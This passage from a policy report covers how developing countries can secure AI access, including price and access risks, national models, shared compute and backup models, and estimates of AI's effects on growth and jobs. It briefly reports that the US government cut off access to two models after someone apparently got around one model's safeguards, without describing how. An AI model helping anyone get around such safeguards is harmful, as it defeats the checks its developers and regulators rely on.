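Open weights should offer some protection against a price rise because other companies can run the same model, but they don't guarantee that anyone will charge less. In August Doubleword, a hosting company, advertised V4-Flash at $0.18 per million output tokens, far below DeepSeek's new price. For the larger V4-Pro, it charged $3.96, the same as DeepSeek's peak rate.

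A ministry could also run the model itself, but it would have to pay for enough chips to handle the busiest hour and leave many of them idle at night. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, so just holding it in memory takes a large server. For most governments, protecting sensitive data or having a backup is a better reason to run the model themselves than saving money.

### How access can disappear

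On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of the world's strongest models. The order included foreigners inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

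A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, then lifted the restrictions on both companies. The paper describes the episode as a reminder of how much the rest of the world depends on American decisions.

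A typical AI farm adviser would probably have kept working, because the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models. The people most at risk were those who needed the strongest model, such as a team defending a power grid from hackers. But the speed of the order matters to everyone, because a ministry that loses its only model in an afternoon can't spend six weeks testing a replacement in ten languages.

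In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, could buy. The standard cap was about 50,000 chips per country through 2027, with an exemption for small orders. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. Few low-income countries would have come near the cap, but it could have constrained India's larger plans.

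Sanctions can also interrupt access to ordinary software. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. India had not adopted those sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

Open-weight models are harder to withdraw, since a government that has downloaded a copy can keep running it. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model. Other licences are narrower, such as Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, which gave companies based in the European Union no right to use its image-reading models directly. Licences can also become more generous. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi stopped requiring royalties from large commercial users of its Falcon 40B model.

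The World Bank found that the open share of notable new models has fallen since 2020, which is a warning about future releases. Buyers can still have a better choice of open models if companies release many more models of both kinds, and the quality of the best open model matters more to them than the share. In DeepSeek's published results, V4.1-Flash matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on one software engineering test (74.2 to 74.0) but scores well below it on a hard academic exam (36.8 to 56.3). A service that reads out approved farming guidance needs little of the academic knowledge tested in that exam.

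### Rules that come with the model

Suppliers also decide how a model behaves and how long they keep users' data. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse, which a health ministry might not be able to accept. Its safeguards also send many biology questions to a less capable model, because the answers could also help someone make a weapon. This precaution is reasonable, but a health service would have to check how it affects ordinary questions about infections.

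A supplier can also replace the model. In September DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would start sending requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash four days later. DeepSeek said the new model was better, and charged less for it. But a clinic that had tested V4-Pro's answers in Hausa would then be giving patients answers from a model it had never tested. The Economic Survey 2025-26 makes the related complaint that users of closed models can't know what the owner has changed or how the change affects the answers. A clinic that ran its own copy of V4-Pro could choose when to switch.

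### National and regional models

Several countries have responded by producing their own models, but many of these are adapted versions of foreign ones.

| Model | Led from | Starting point | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M (2025) | India | Mistral Small, from France | 24 billion |
| Sarvam 105B (2026) | India | Trained from scratch | 105 billion |
| Qwen-SEA-LION (2025) | Singapore | Alibaba's Qwen, from China | 32 billion |
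| Latam-GPT (2026) | Chile | Meta's Llama, from the United States | 70 billion |
| InkubaLM (2024) | South Africa | Trained from scratch | 0.4 billion |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | United Arab Emirates | Trained from scratch | 180 billion |

Singapore, Chile and the Emirates are high-income economies, so the only developing countries in this list are India and South Africa. Lelapa AI's model InkubaLM covers five African languages and is small enough to run on cheap devices. It is designed for limited tasks such as translation, so it is a poor substitute for a general chatbot.

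Adapting a foreign model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Latam-GPT's developers reported an initial budget of about $550,000. By comparison, the Indian government promised Sarvam, the start-up behind the two Indian models, 4,096 advanced chips, with a subsidy of about 990 million rupees ($11 million). An adapted model keeps working if the foreign original becomes unavailable, but it will gradually fall behind newer models unless someone supplies a newer base.

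Large general models have mostly done best in independent tests. In 2024 AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, tested more than 40 models on exam questions in 11 Indian languages. GPT-4o came first, answering more than 70 percent correctly. Models tuned for particular Indian languages did only slightly better than guessing, and worse than open general models.

In *IrokoBench* (2024), David Adelani and colleagues compared general models on reasoning, maths and knowledge questions in African languages. The best open model reached only 63 percent of GPT-4o's performance. An African government that chose an open model in 2024 for the sake of independence could therefore have got much worse answers.

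Both tests are old and did not cover Sarvam's 2026 models or today's leading general ones. They are also a poor guide to narrow tasks, where a local model can do better, as the compact model that detected hate speech on Nigerian Twitter did. Developers' own results deserve more caution because some developers also run or help create the tests. AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION, runs a leading test of Southeast Asian languages, and Falcon's developer helped create a widely used Arabic one.

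There is little evidence on how much people use locally built models, and most of it suggests low use. Indian media reported that Sarvam-M had only a few hundred downloads in its first two days. But download counts exclude people who use a model through the company's own service, and a model can matter because of one large customer. In 2025 the agency that runs Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, chose Sarvam to provide voice services on the agency's own computers so that identity data would not leave its premises. That control over data may justify choosing a local supplier even if a foreign model scores higher on an exam.

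### Subsidised chips and shared data centres

In 2024 the Indian government gave the IndiaAI Mission about 103.7 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years. The mission offers start-ups and researchers access to more than 38,000 chips at an average of about 65 rupees (70 cents) an hour. Many projects can share these chips, which helps small teams that could never buy a cluster.

The subsidy makes chips cheaper for start-ups but leaves India dependent on foreign supply. When the finance ministry reran its data-centre simulation with foreign demand growing almost twice as fast, chips cost more, and operators waited longer for loans because their projects looked less profitable.

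Sarvam's $11 million would pay for about seven years of the hypothetical voice service on DeepSeek at peak rates. The two purchases are not equivalent, because Sarvam's models can serve many users and its engineers learn from building them. But the comparison shows what a government gives up if few people use the models.

Countries can also lower their costs by sharing data centres. If a country rents a cluster for $2 per chip-hour and uses it 20 percent of the time, each useful hour costs $10. If four such countries share the cluster and together use it 80 percent of the time, the cost falls to $2.50. The African company Cassava Technologies announced a similar commercial plan in 2025, starting in South Africa and extending to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Countries sharing a data centre would need to agree on whose work comes first when demand is high and whether the host country's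 courts could demand another country's data.

### How much independence is worth paying for

India's Economic Survey gives several reasons to build domestic AI capability. It expects governments to use AI as a bargaining tool, as they already do with semiconductors and critical minerals, and this could limit India's diplomatic choices. It also argues that engineers learn by doing and seldom write down this "underground knowledge". Small models run on local machines could keep sensitive health and defence work under national control. Yet the Survey calls complete self-sufficiency "neither feasible nor efficient".

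The World Bank reaches a similar conclusion for a wider group of countries. It thinks full sovereignty is unlikely to work, because even a country with its own model would need foreign chips, software and researchers. A government can still control the parts that matter most to its citizens, such as health records and the rules for who gets benefits.

The economist David Grigorian is more worried about public money. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published by the Center for Global Development, he warns that many governments are already deep in debt and often measure the full budget cost of AI industrial policies poorly. He would rather they improve governance and create conditions in which businesses can use AI productively.

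The cost of tax breaks can go unnoticed. India has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers data centres tax exemptions and discounted electricity. Suppose a data centre earns $100 million a year and would normally pay 25 percent in tax. A 20-year holiday would cost the government $500 million, which no ministry would record as spending on AI. If the company would have gone elsewhere without the offer, the government has lost no tax revenue, but it may still be paying for the extra power supply.

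Others want poorer countries to be more ambitious. Arab News' *How developing countries can make the most of AI* proposes that they pool their investment, as countries do in CERN, the European physics laboratory, because none can afford to invest enough alone. United Nations University argues that aid should pay for data centres and AI talent as it once paid for roads and ports. If progress is fast and the best models stay far ahead of cheap ones, a country without access to the best models could lose much more than a subscription would have cost.

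CERN's yearly budget, however, is under $2 billion, less than 0.3 percent of what five American firms expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. DeepSeek is a more hopeful precedent. In 2024 it put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, and the World Bank then classed China as an upper-middle-income country. But that figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips, and China already had a vast supply of engineers. A similar project might be realistic for India or Brazil, but Uganda would probably be paying for a model built mostly by others.

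Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy suggest that countries can also protect themselves by controlling something the leading AI countries need. Malaysia's chip-packaging plants might give it some influence. Few low-income countries have anything comparable, so they need ways to limit the damage from losing a supplier.

### Keeping a second model ready

The cheapest protection is a tested replacement. A government can keep its approved guidance, past questions and software separate from any one model, and send a small share of real traffic to a second supplier. It can also store a copy of an open-weight model and arrange in advance for a domestic or regional company to run it in an emergency.

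If experts checked 2,000 of the backup's answers in each of ten languages, at a hypothetical $1 per answer, each round would cost $20,000 and four rounds a year would cost $80,000. That is about 5 percent of the voice service's yearly DeepSeek bill at peak rates and less than 1 percent of Sarvam's subsidy. The backup might give slightly worse answers, but farmers and patients could still use the service.

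The two suppliers should not share the same weakness. A single US export order could cut off two American models, and a single power cut could take down two services that rent chips from the same data centre. An American model with a locally hosted Chinese backup would be safer in this respect, provided both had passed the same tests. Contracts should also require suppliers to give notice before changing or retiring a model, although no contract can override an export order.

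## Economy-wide estimates of growth, jobs and trade

Trials show that some AI tools help pupils, farmers or office workers. Whether such gains would make a whole country noticeably richer depends on how much of its economy the tools affect.

### From tasks to national productivity

Economists usually start from a result called Hulten's theorem. If firms save 10 percent on an activity that makes up 5 percent of the economy, national productivity rises by about 0.5 percent (0.10 × 0.05). For AI, they multiply three numbers:

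*Productivity gain ≈ share of economic activity in exposed tasks × share of those tasks in which people use AI × average cost saving*

Daron Acemoglu's estimate for the United States is based on exposed tasks, which are those that AI could automate or assist. According to *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), he assumed that exposed tasks account for 20 percent of wages, that using AI would be profitable in 23 percent of them within ten years, and that it would cut labour costs in those tasks by 27 percent. Labour makes up about 57 percent of the cost of such tasks, according to *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), so the total saving is about 15 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of 0.7 percent over the decade (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15).

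The table applies the formula to two imaginary economies. The exposed shares are the IMF's estimates for jobs in advanced and low-income economies. The higher rate of use is a middle scenario for the United States from the OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), based on how earlier digital technologies spread. The lower rate, 10 percent, is hypothetical. Chaar and colleagues found no clear evidence that AI saves more per task in rich countries than in poor ones, so both columns use Acemoglu's 15 percent.

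| | High-income economy | Low-income economy |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 60% | 26% |
| Share of exposed tasks in which people use AI | 40% | 10% |
| Average cost saving | 15% | 15% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 3.6% | 0.4% |

The low-income economy's gain depends most on how widely it uses AI. Matching the high-income economy's rate of use would raise the gain from 0.4 to 1.6 percent. Matching its mix of jobs, with no change in use, would raise the gain to 0.9 percent, and doubling the saving per task would raise it to 0.8 percent.

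One weakness of this example is that it uses the exposed share of jobs instead of the exposed share of economic activity, which can be much larger. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

### How many jobs are exposed

The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It could make workers more productive in another 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income countries.

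These figures build on joint research with the ILO, the United Nations labour agency. Researchers scored 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations for how well generative AI could do them. They treat an occupation as open to automation if AI scores highly on nearly all of its tasks. If the scores are mixed, AI is more likely to help the worker.

The IMF's shares are much higher (60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries) because it uses a looser definition, counting every occupation with an exposure score above the median. By construction, that includes about half of all occupations. Both methods estimate what AI could do, not how many people will lose their jobs.

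The ILO warns that AI may disrupt jobs in developing countries before it raises productivity, partly because of gaps in digital access. A call centre in Manila where jobs are at risk already has the computers and internet connections needed to use AI, while a rural teacher who could benefit from it may have neither.

### The main growth projections

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and got a result nearly ten times as high. They assumed that 60 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, that using it is profitable in half of those, and that it saves 40 percent of labour costs.

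Cerutti and colleagues chose values between these two extremes for the United States. They then scaled the gain for other regions by exposure and an index of preparedness, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Low-income countries score 0.35 on the index and the United States scores 0.77, so a low-income country with the same jobs as the United States would get 45 percent of the American gain. Finally, they put these gains into a model of the world economy in which higher productivity also leads to more investment.

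| Estimate | Economies | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | Productivity up 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | United States | Productivity up 6.8% |
| Cerutti and colleagues | United States | GDP up 1.8% to 5.4% |
| Cerutti and colleagues | Low-income countries | GDP up 0.9% to 2.7% |
| OECD projection cited by Chaar and colleagues | OECD and G20 countries least ready for AI | Productivity up about 0.5% to 3% |

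The IMF range may overstate the gains for low-income countries. These countries score almost half as high as the United States on preparedness, but Chaar and colleagues note that their use of ChatGPT is only about a tenth of the high-income level. The range also assumes that every country can get the AI technology it wants. When Cerutti and colleagues assumed that export restrictions or shortages halved the productivity gains in most developing countries, the US gain was more than three times that of low-income countries.

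For its 2026 report, the World Bank extended Acemoglu's method to 52 countries. It expects productivity gains in advanced economies to be more than double those in developing ones, and attributes two-thirds of the gap to lower use of AI and one-third to lower exposure, meaning that fewer jobs suit AI. The two causes are hard to separate because lower exposure probably accounts for part of the lower use. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) finds that a country that scores 0.10 higher on its exposure index has about 20 more AI users per 100 working-age people.

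In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, potential growth in the 2020s rises from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in developing countries and from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced ones. Potential growth is the fastest rate an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. The report credits the figures to Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm, who had published an earlier set of scenarios in the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026).

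The earlier scenarios gave every group of countries the same productivity boost, which Kose and Stamm called "especially optimistic" for developing economies. The most favourable scenario assumed that the world would match the strongest ten years of productivity growth on record, so it was not an estimate of what AI can do. In the later report, the boost is 2.4 points in advanced economies and 0.8 in developing ones. The World Bank must have changed the assumptions, apparently to reflect lower exposure to AI and lower use of it in poorer countries.

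The dates are also a problem. Six years of the decade had passed by the start of 2026, so AI would have to add 6 points a year from 2026 to 2029 to raise the decade's average by 2.4 points. The scenario is more useful as an illustration of how much faster economies might grow in a good decade than as a forecast for this one.

If developing countries did grow by 4.9 percent a year for ten years instead of 4.1 percent, their economies would be about 8 percent larger at the end. That would be valuable, but it gives little support to the World Bank's claim, in its press release, that AI could let them do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

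### Whether the projections underestimate AI

Most of these estimates assume AI far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. For example, Aghion and Bunel took their 40 percent saving from studies published in 2023, one of which tested the first version of ChatGPT. Newer models can do more kinds of tasks with less help, so the exposed share and the saving should now be higher.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* tries to allow for continued progress and projects a 20 percent productivity gain over ten years. However, it seems to treat a 175 percent rise in workers' productivity as a 175 percent cost saving, which is impossible because a saving cannot exceed 100 percent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64 percent. The projection also seems to assume that people use AI in every exposed task. With a 64 percent saving and Acemoglu's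 other inputs, the gain would be about 1.7 percent, which is more than twice Acemoglu's estimate but far below 20 percent.

Gains on individual tasks may also shrink before they reach the wider economy. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish records in which adopting chatbots had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours. Employers may have kept some of the gain, so productivity could still have risen. Acemoglu also expects firms to automate the easiest tasks first, which would make later gains smaller.

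AI would change poor countries most if it could do manual work. The World Bank projects that AI will affect 25 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries by 2035 if it improves at a moderate pace, and more than 50 percent if it spreads to routine manual tasks. But a tomato-picking machine is worth buying only if it costs less than the workers it replaces, so farms in low-wage countries may be among the last to use one.

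### Outsourced office work

Overall job losses in developing countries have been hard to detect. The World Bank cites a study of online job postings in 84 economies after ChatGPT's release. Postings for jobs that AI can replace fell clearly in high-income countries, but the fall elsewhere was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

The losses are easier to see in office work. The World Bank reports that monthly job listings in South Asia have fallen by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that AI can most readily replace. Hiring slowed more at firms with foreign owners or customers than at local ones. These figures cover the whole region, so the fall in India may differ. Fewer listings hurt graduates looking for a first job, but they don't necessarily mean that existing workers were dismissed.

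Freelancers seem to have lost more. In *Automation without Borders*, Betai and Chen (2026) studied an online marketplace where 91 percent of transactions cross borders. They compared skills that AI does well, such as proofreading, with skills it does badly, such as soldering, before and after ChatGPT's launch. They estimate that between the launch and the end of 2024, AI reduced the number of contracts going to developing countries by 34 percent and their value by 43 to 53 percent. They found no such effect in developed countries.

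The number of active freelancers fell by 35 percent. Those who stayed won 37 percent fewer jobs, but each job paid 41 percent more, so their total earnings did not clearly change.

These estimates compare a skill with average exposure to a hypothetical one that AI cannot perform at all, so they are not a direct count of lost contracts. The exposure scores are also imperfect. Betai and Chen got them by asking a GPT model how well AI performs each skill, and the programming language COBOL scored almost as low as asbestos removal.

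Still, the pattern fits what some freelancers describe. Newswav's *What AI cost one Filipino freelance writer* profiles Ethel de Borja, who wrote two 30,000-word books a month for 35,000 pesos each. By May 2025 the bookings had stopped.

AI can also help freelancers in poorer countries compete. NUS's *Levelling the playing field* reports that non-native English speakers' earnings improved 5.5 percent relative to native speakers' after ChatGPT was released, although the overall market was shrinking. More recently, the freelance platform Upwork said AI was automating simple jobs faster than it had expected. The value of work on the platform fell 3.6 percent in a year, but spending per client rose 5 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*.

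Many more jobs depend on the large outsourcing companies. Betai and Chen estimate that India's industry employs more than 4 million people. The Philippine industry employs 1.3 million and produces 7 to 11 percent of the country's GDP. AI assistance made customer-support agents in the Philippines about 15 percent more productive, according to the World Bank. At that rate, a company could handle the same number of calls with 13 percent fewer agents. Across the Philippine industry, that would mean about 170,000 fewer jobs, unless lower prices brought in 15 percent more work. AI that handles calls without an agent could eliminate far more jobs.

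Research on services trade more broadly is less alarming. The World Bank cites a 2021 study by Stapleton and O'Kane, which found that AI increased offshoring to developing countries, and a 2026 study by Bastos and Nayyar, which found no measurable effect on American trade in services. The first study came out before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about current AI. In October 2026 the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reported that the South Asian industries most exposed to AI were attracting more international partnerships.

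These results can be consistent with the losses on freelance platforms. A client can stop hiring a freelancer overnight, but a bank may have a contract with its call centre that lasts for years. The freelance figures could therefore be an early warning of losses across the industry. They may also mainly reflect small, simple jobs that AI can replace more easily than a company's whole support operation.

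### Gains for farmers, losses for exporters

AI can help a country's farmers and hurt its exporters at the same time. If an AI adviser helps a Philippine farmer grow more rice, the benefit stays in the Philippines. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with AI, the bank keeps the saving and the Philippines loses the income. The Philippine government can't prevent this by discouraging AI at home, because the bank decides whether to replace the call centre.

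Suppose a country has a GDP of $100 billion, including $20 billion from farming and $8 billion from exported office services. Earlier phone advice raised farm output by an average of 4 percent. If 40 percent of farms use an AI adviser and get the same gain, the country's farm output rises by $320 million. A 4 percent fall in service exports would cancel that gain, and a 10 percent fall would cost the country $800 million.

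Poverty might decline even after the larger fall, because the gains would go to millions of farmers and the direct losses to a much smaller number of better-paid urban workers. But the country would have less foreign currency to pay for imports, and shops and landlords near the call centres would lose customers.

The AI boom also creates exports for low- and middle-income countries, which supply about a third of the world's exports of chips, electronics and other goods used for AI, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. But a country that specialises in call centres can't quickly switch to making electronics. The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could raise global trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, partly by reducing language barriers and the cost of customs checks.

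Forecasts for individual countries remain very uncertain. The World Bank lists Egypt both among countries where AI could cause substantial job losses in exported services and among those where it is likely to increase export employment.

### What the models and statistics miss

The standard formula leaves out many of the intended benefits of an applied AI strategy. It counts cost savings at work, so it misses the value of a longer or healthier life. Better schooling raises output only once pupils start work, which for most young children is more than ten years away. Many countries also measure the output of public clinics and schools by what the government spends on them, so GDP does not rise when a clinic makes fewer mistakes on the same budget.

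Farming is another large gap, because the usual exposure scores count most farm work as not exposed to generative AI. In the example above, the farm adviser added 0.3 percent to GDP, almost as much as the formula gave for all exposed work in the low-income economy. The formula would have missed most of this gain. The effects on informal businesses are also hard to measure, because many keep no accounts and official figures rely on occasional surveys.

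Some of the omissions make the projections too optimistic. The IMF's model leaves out unemployment, the difficulty of reorganising firms around AI, and the early dip of the J-curve.

No country's official statistics yet isolate AI's effect on growth. In the low-income example, AI adds about 0.04 percentage points a year. By comparison, *Global Monthly July 2026* (Albert, Selcuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that statisticians revised the euro area's growth for the first quarter of 2026 by 0.3 points, from a small rise to a small fall. In a poor country, a single bad harvest could hide AI's effect for years.

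Even a large change would be hard to attribute to AI, because nobody can observe the same country without it. The World Bank cites an estimate that AI had made American workers 2.2 percent more productive by 2026 than a January 2020 forecast predicted, but the pandemic and the spread of remote work could also explain the difference.

Comparisons between firms are more informative. The World Bank cites a study of 12,000 European firms that found adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average between 2019 and 2024. Researchers could make the same comparison in India or Kenya if they had several years of records on firms' output and use of AI, but they would still miss most farms and informal businesses.
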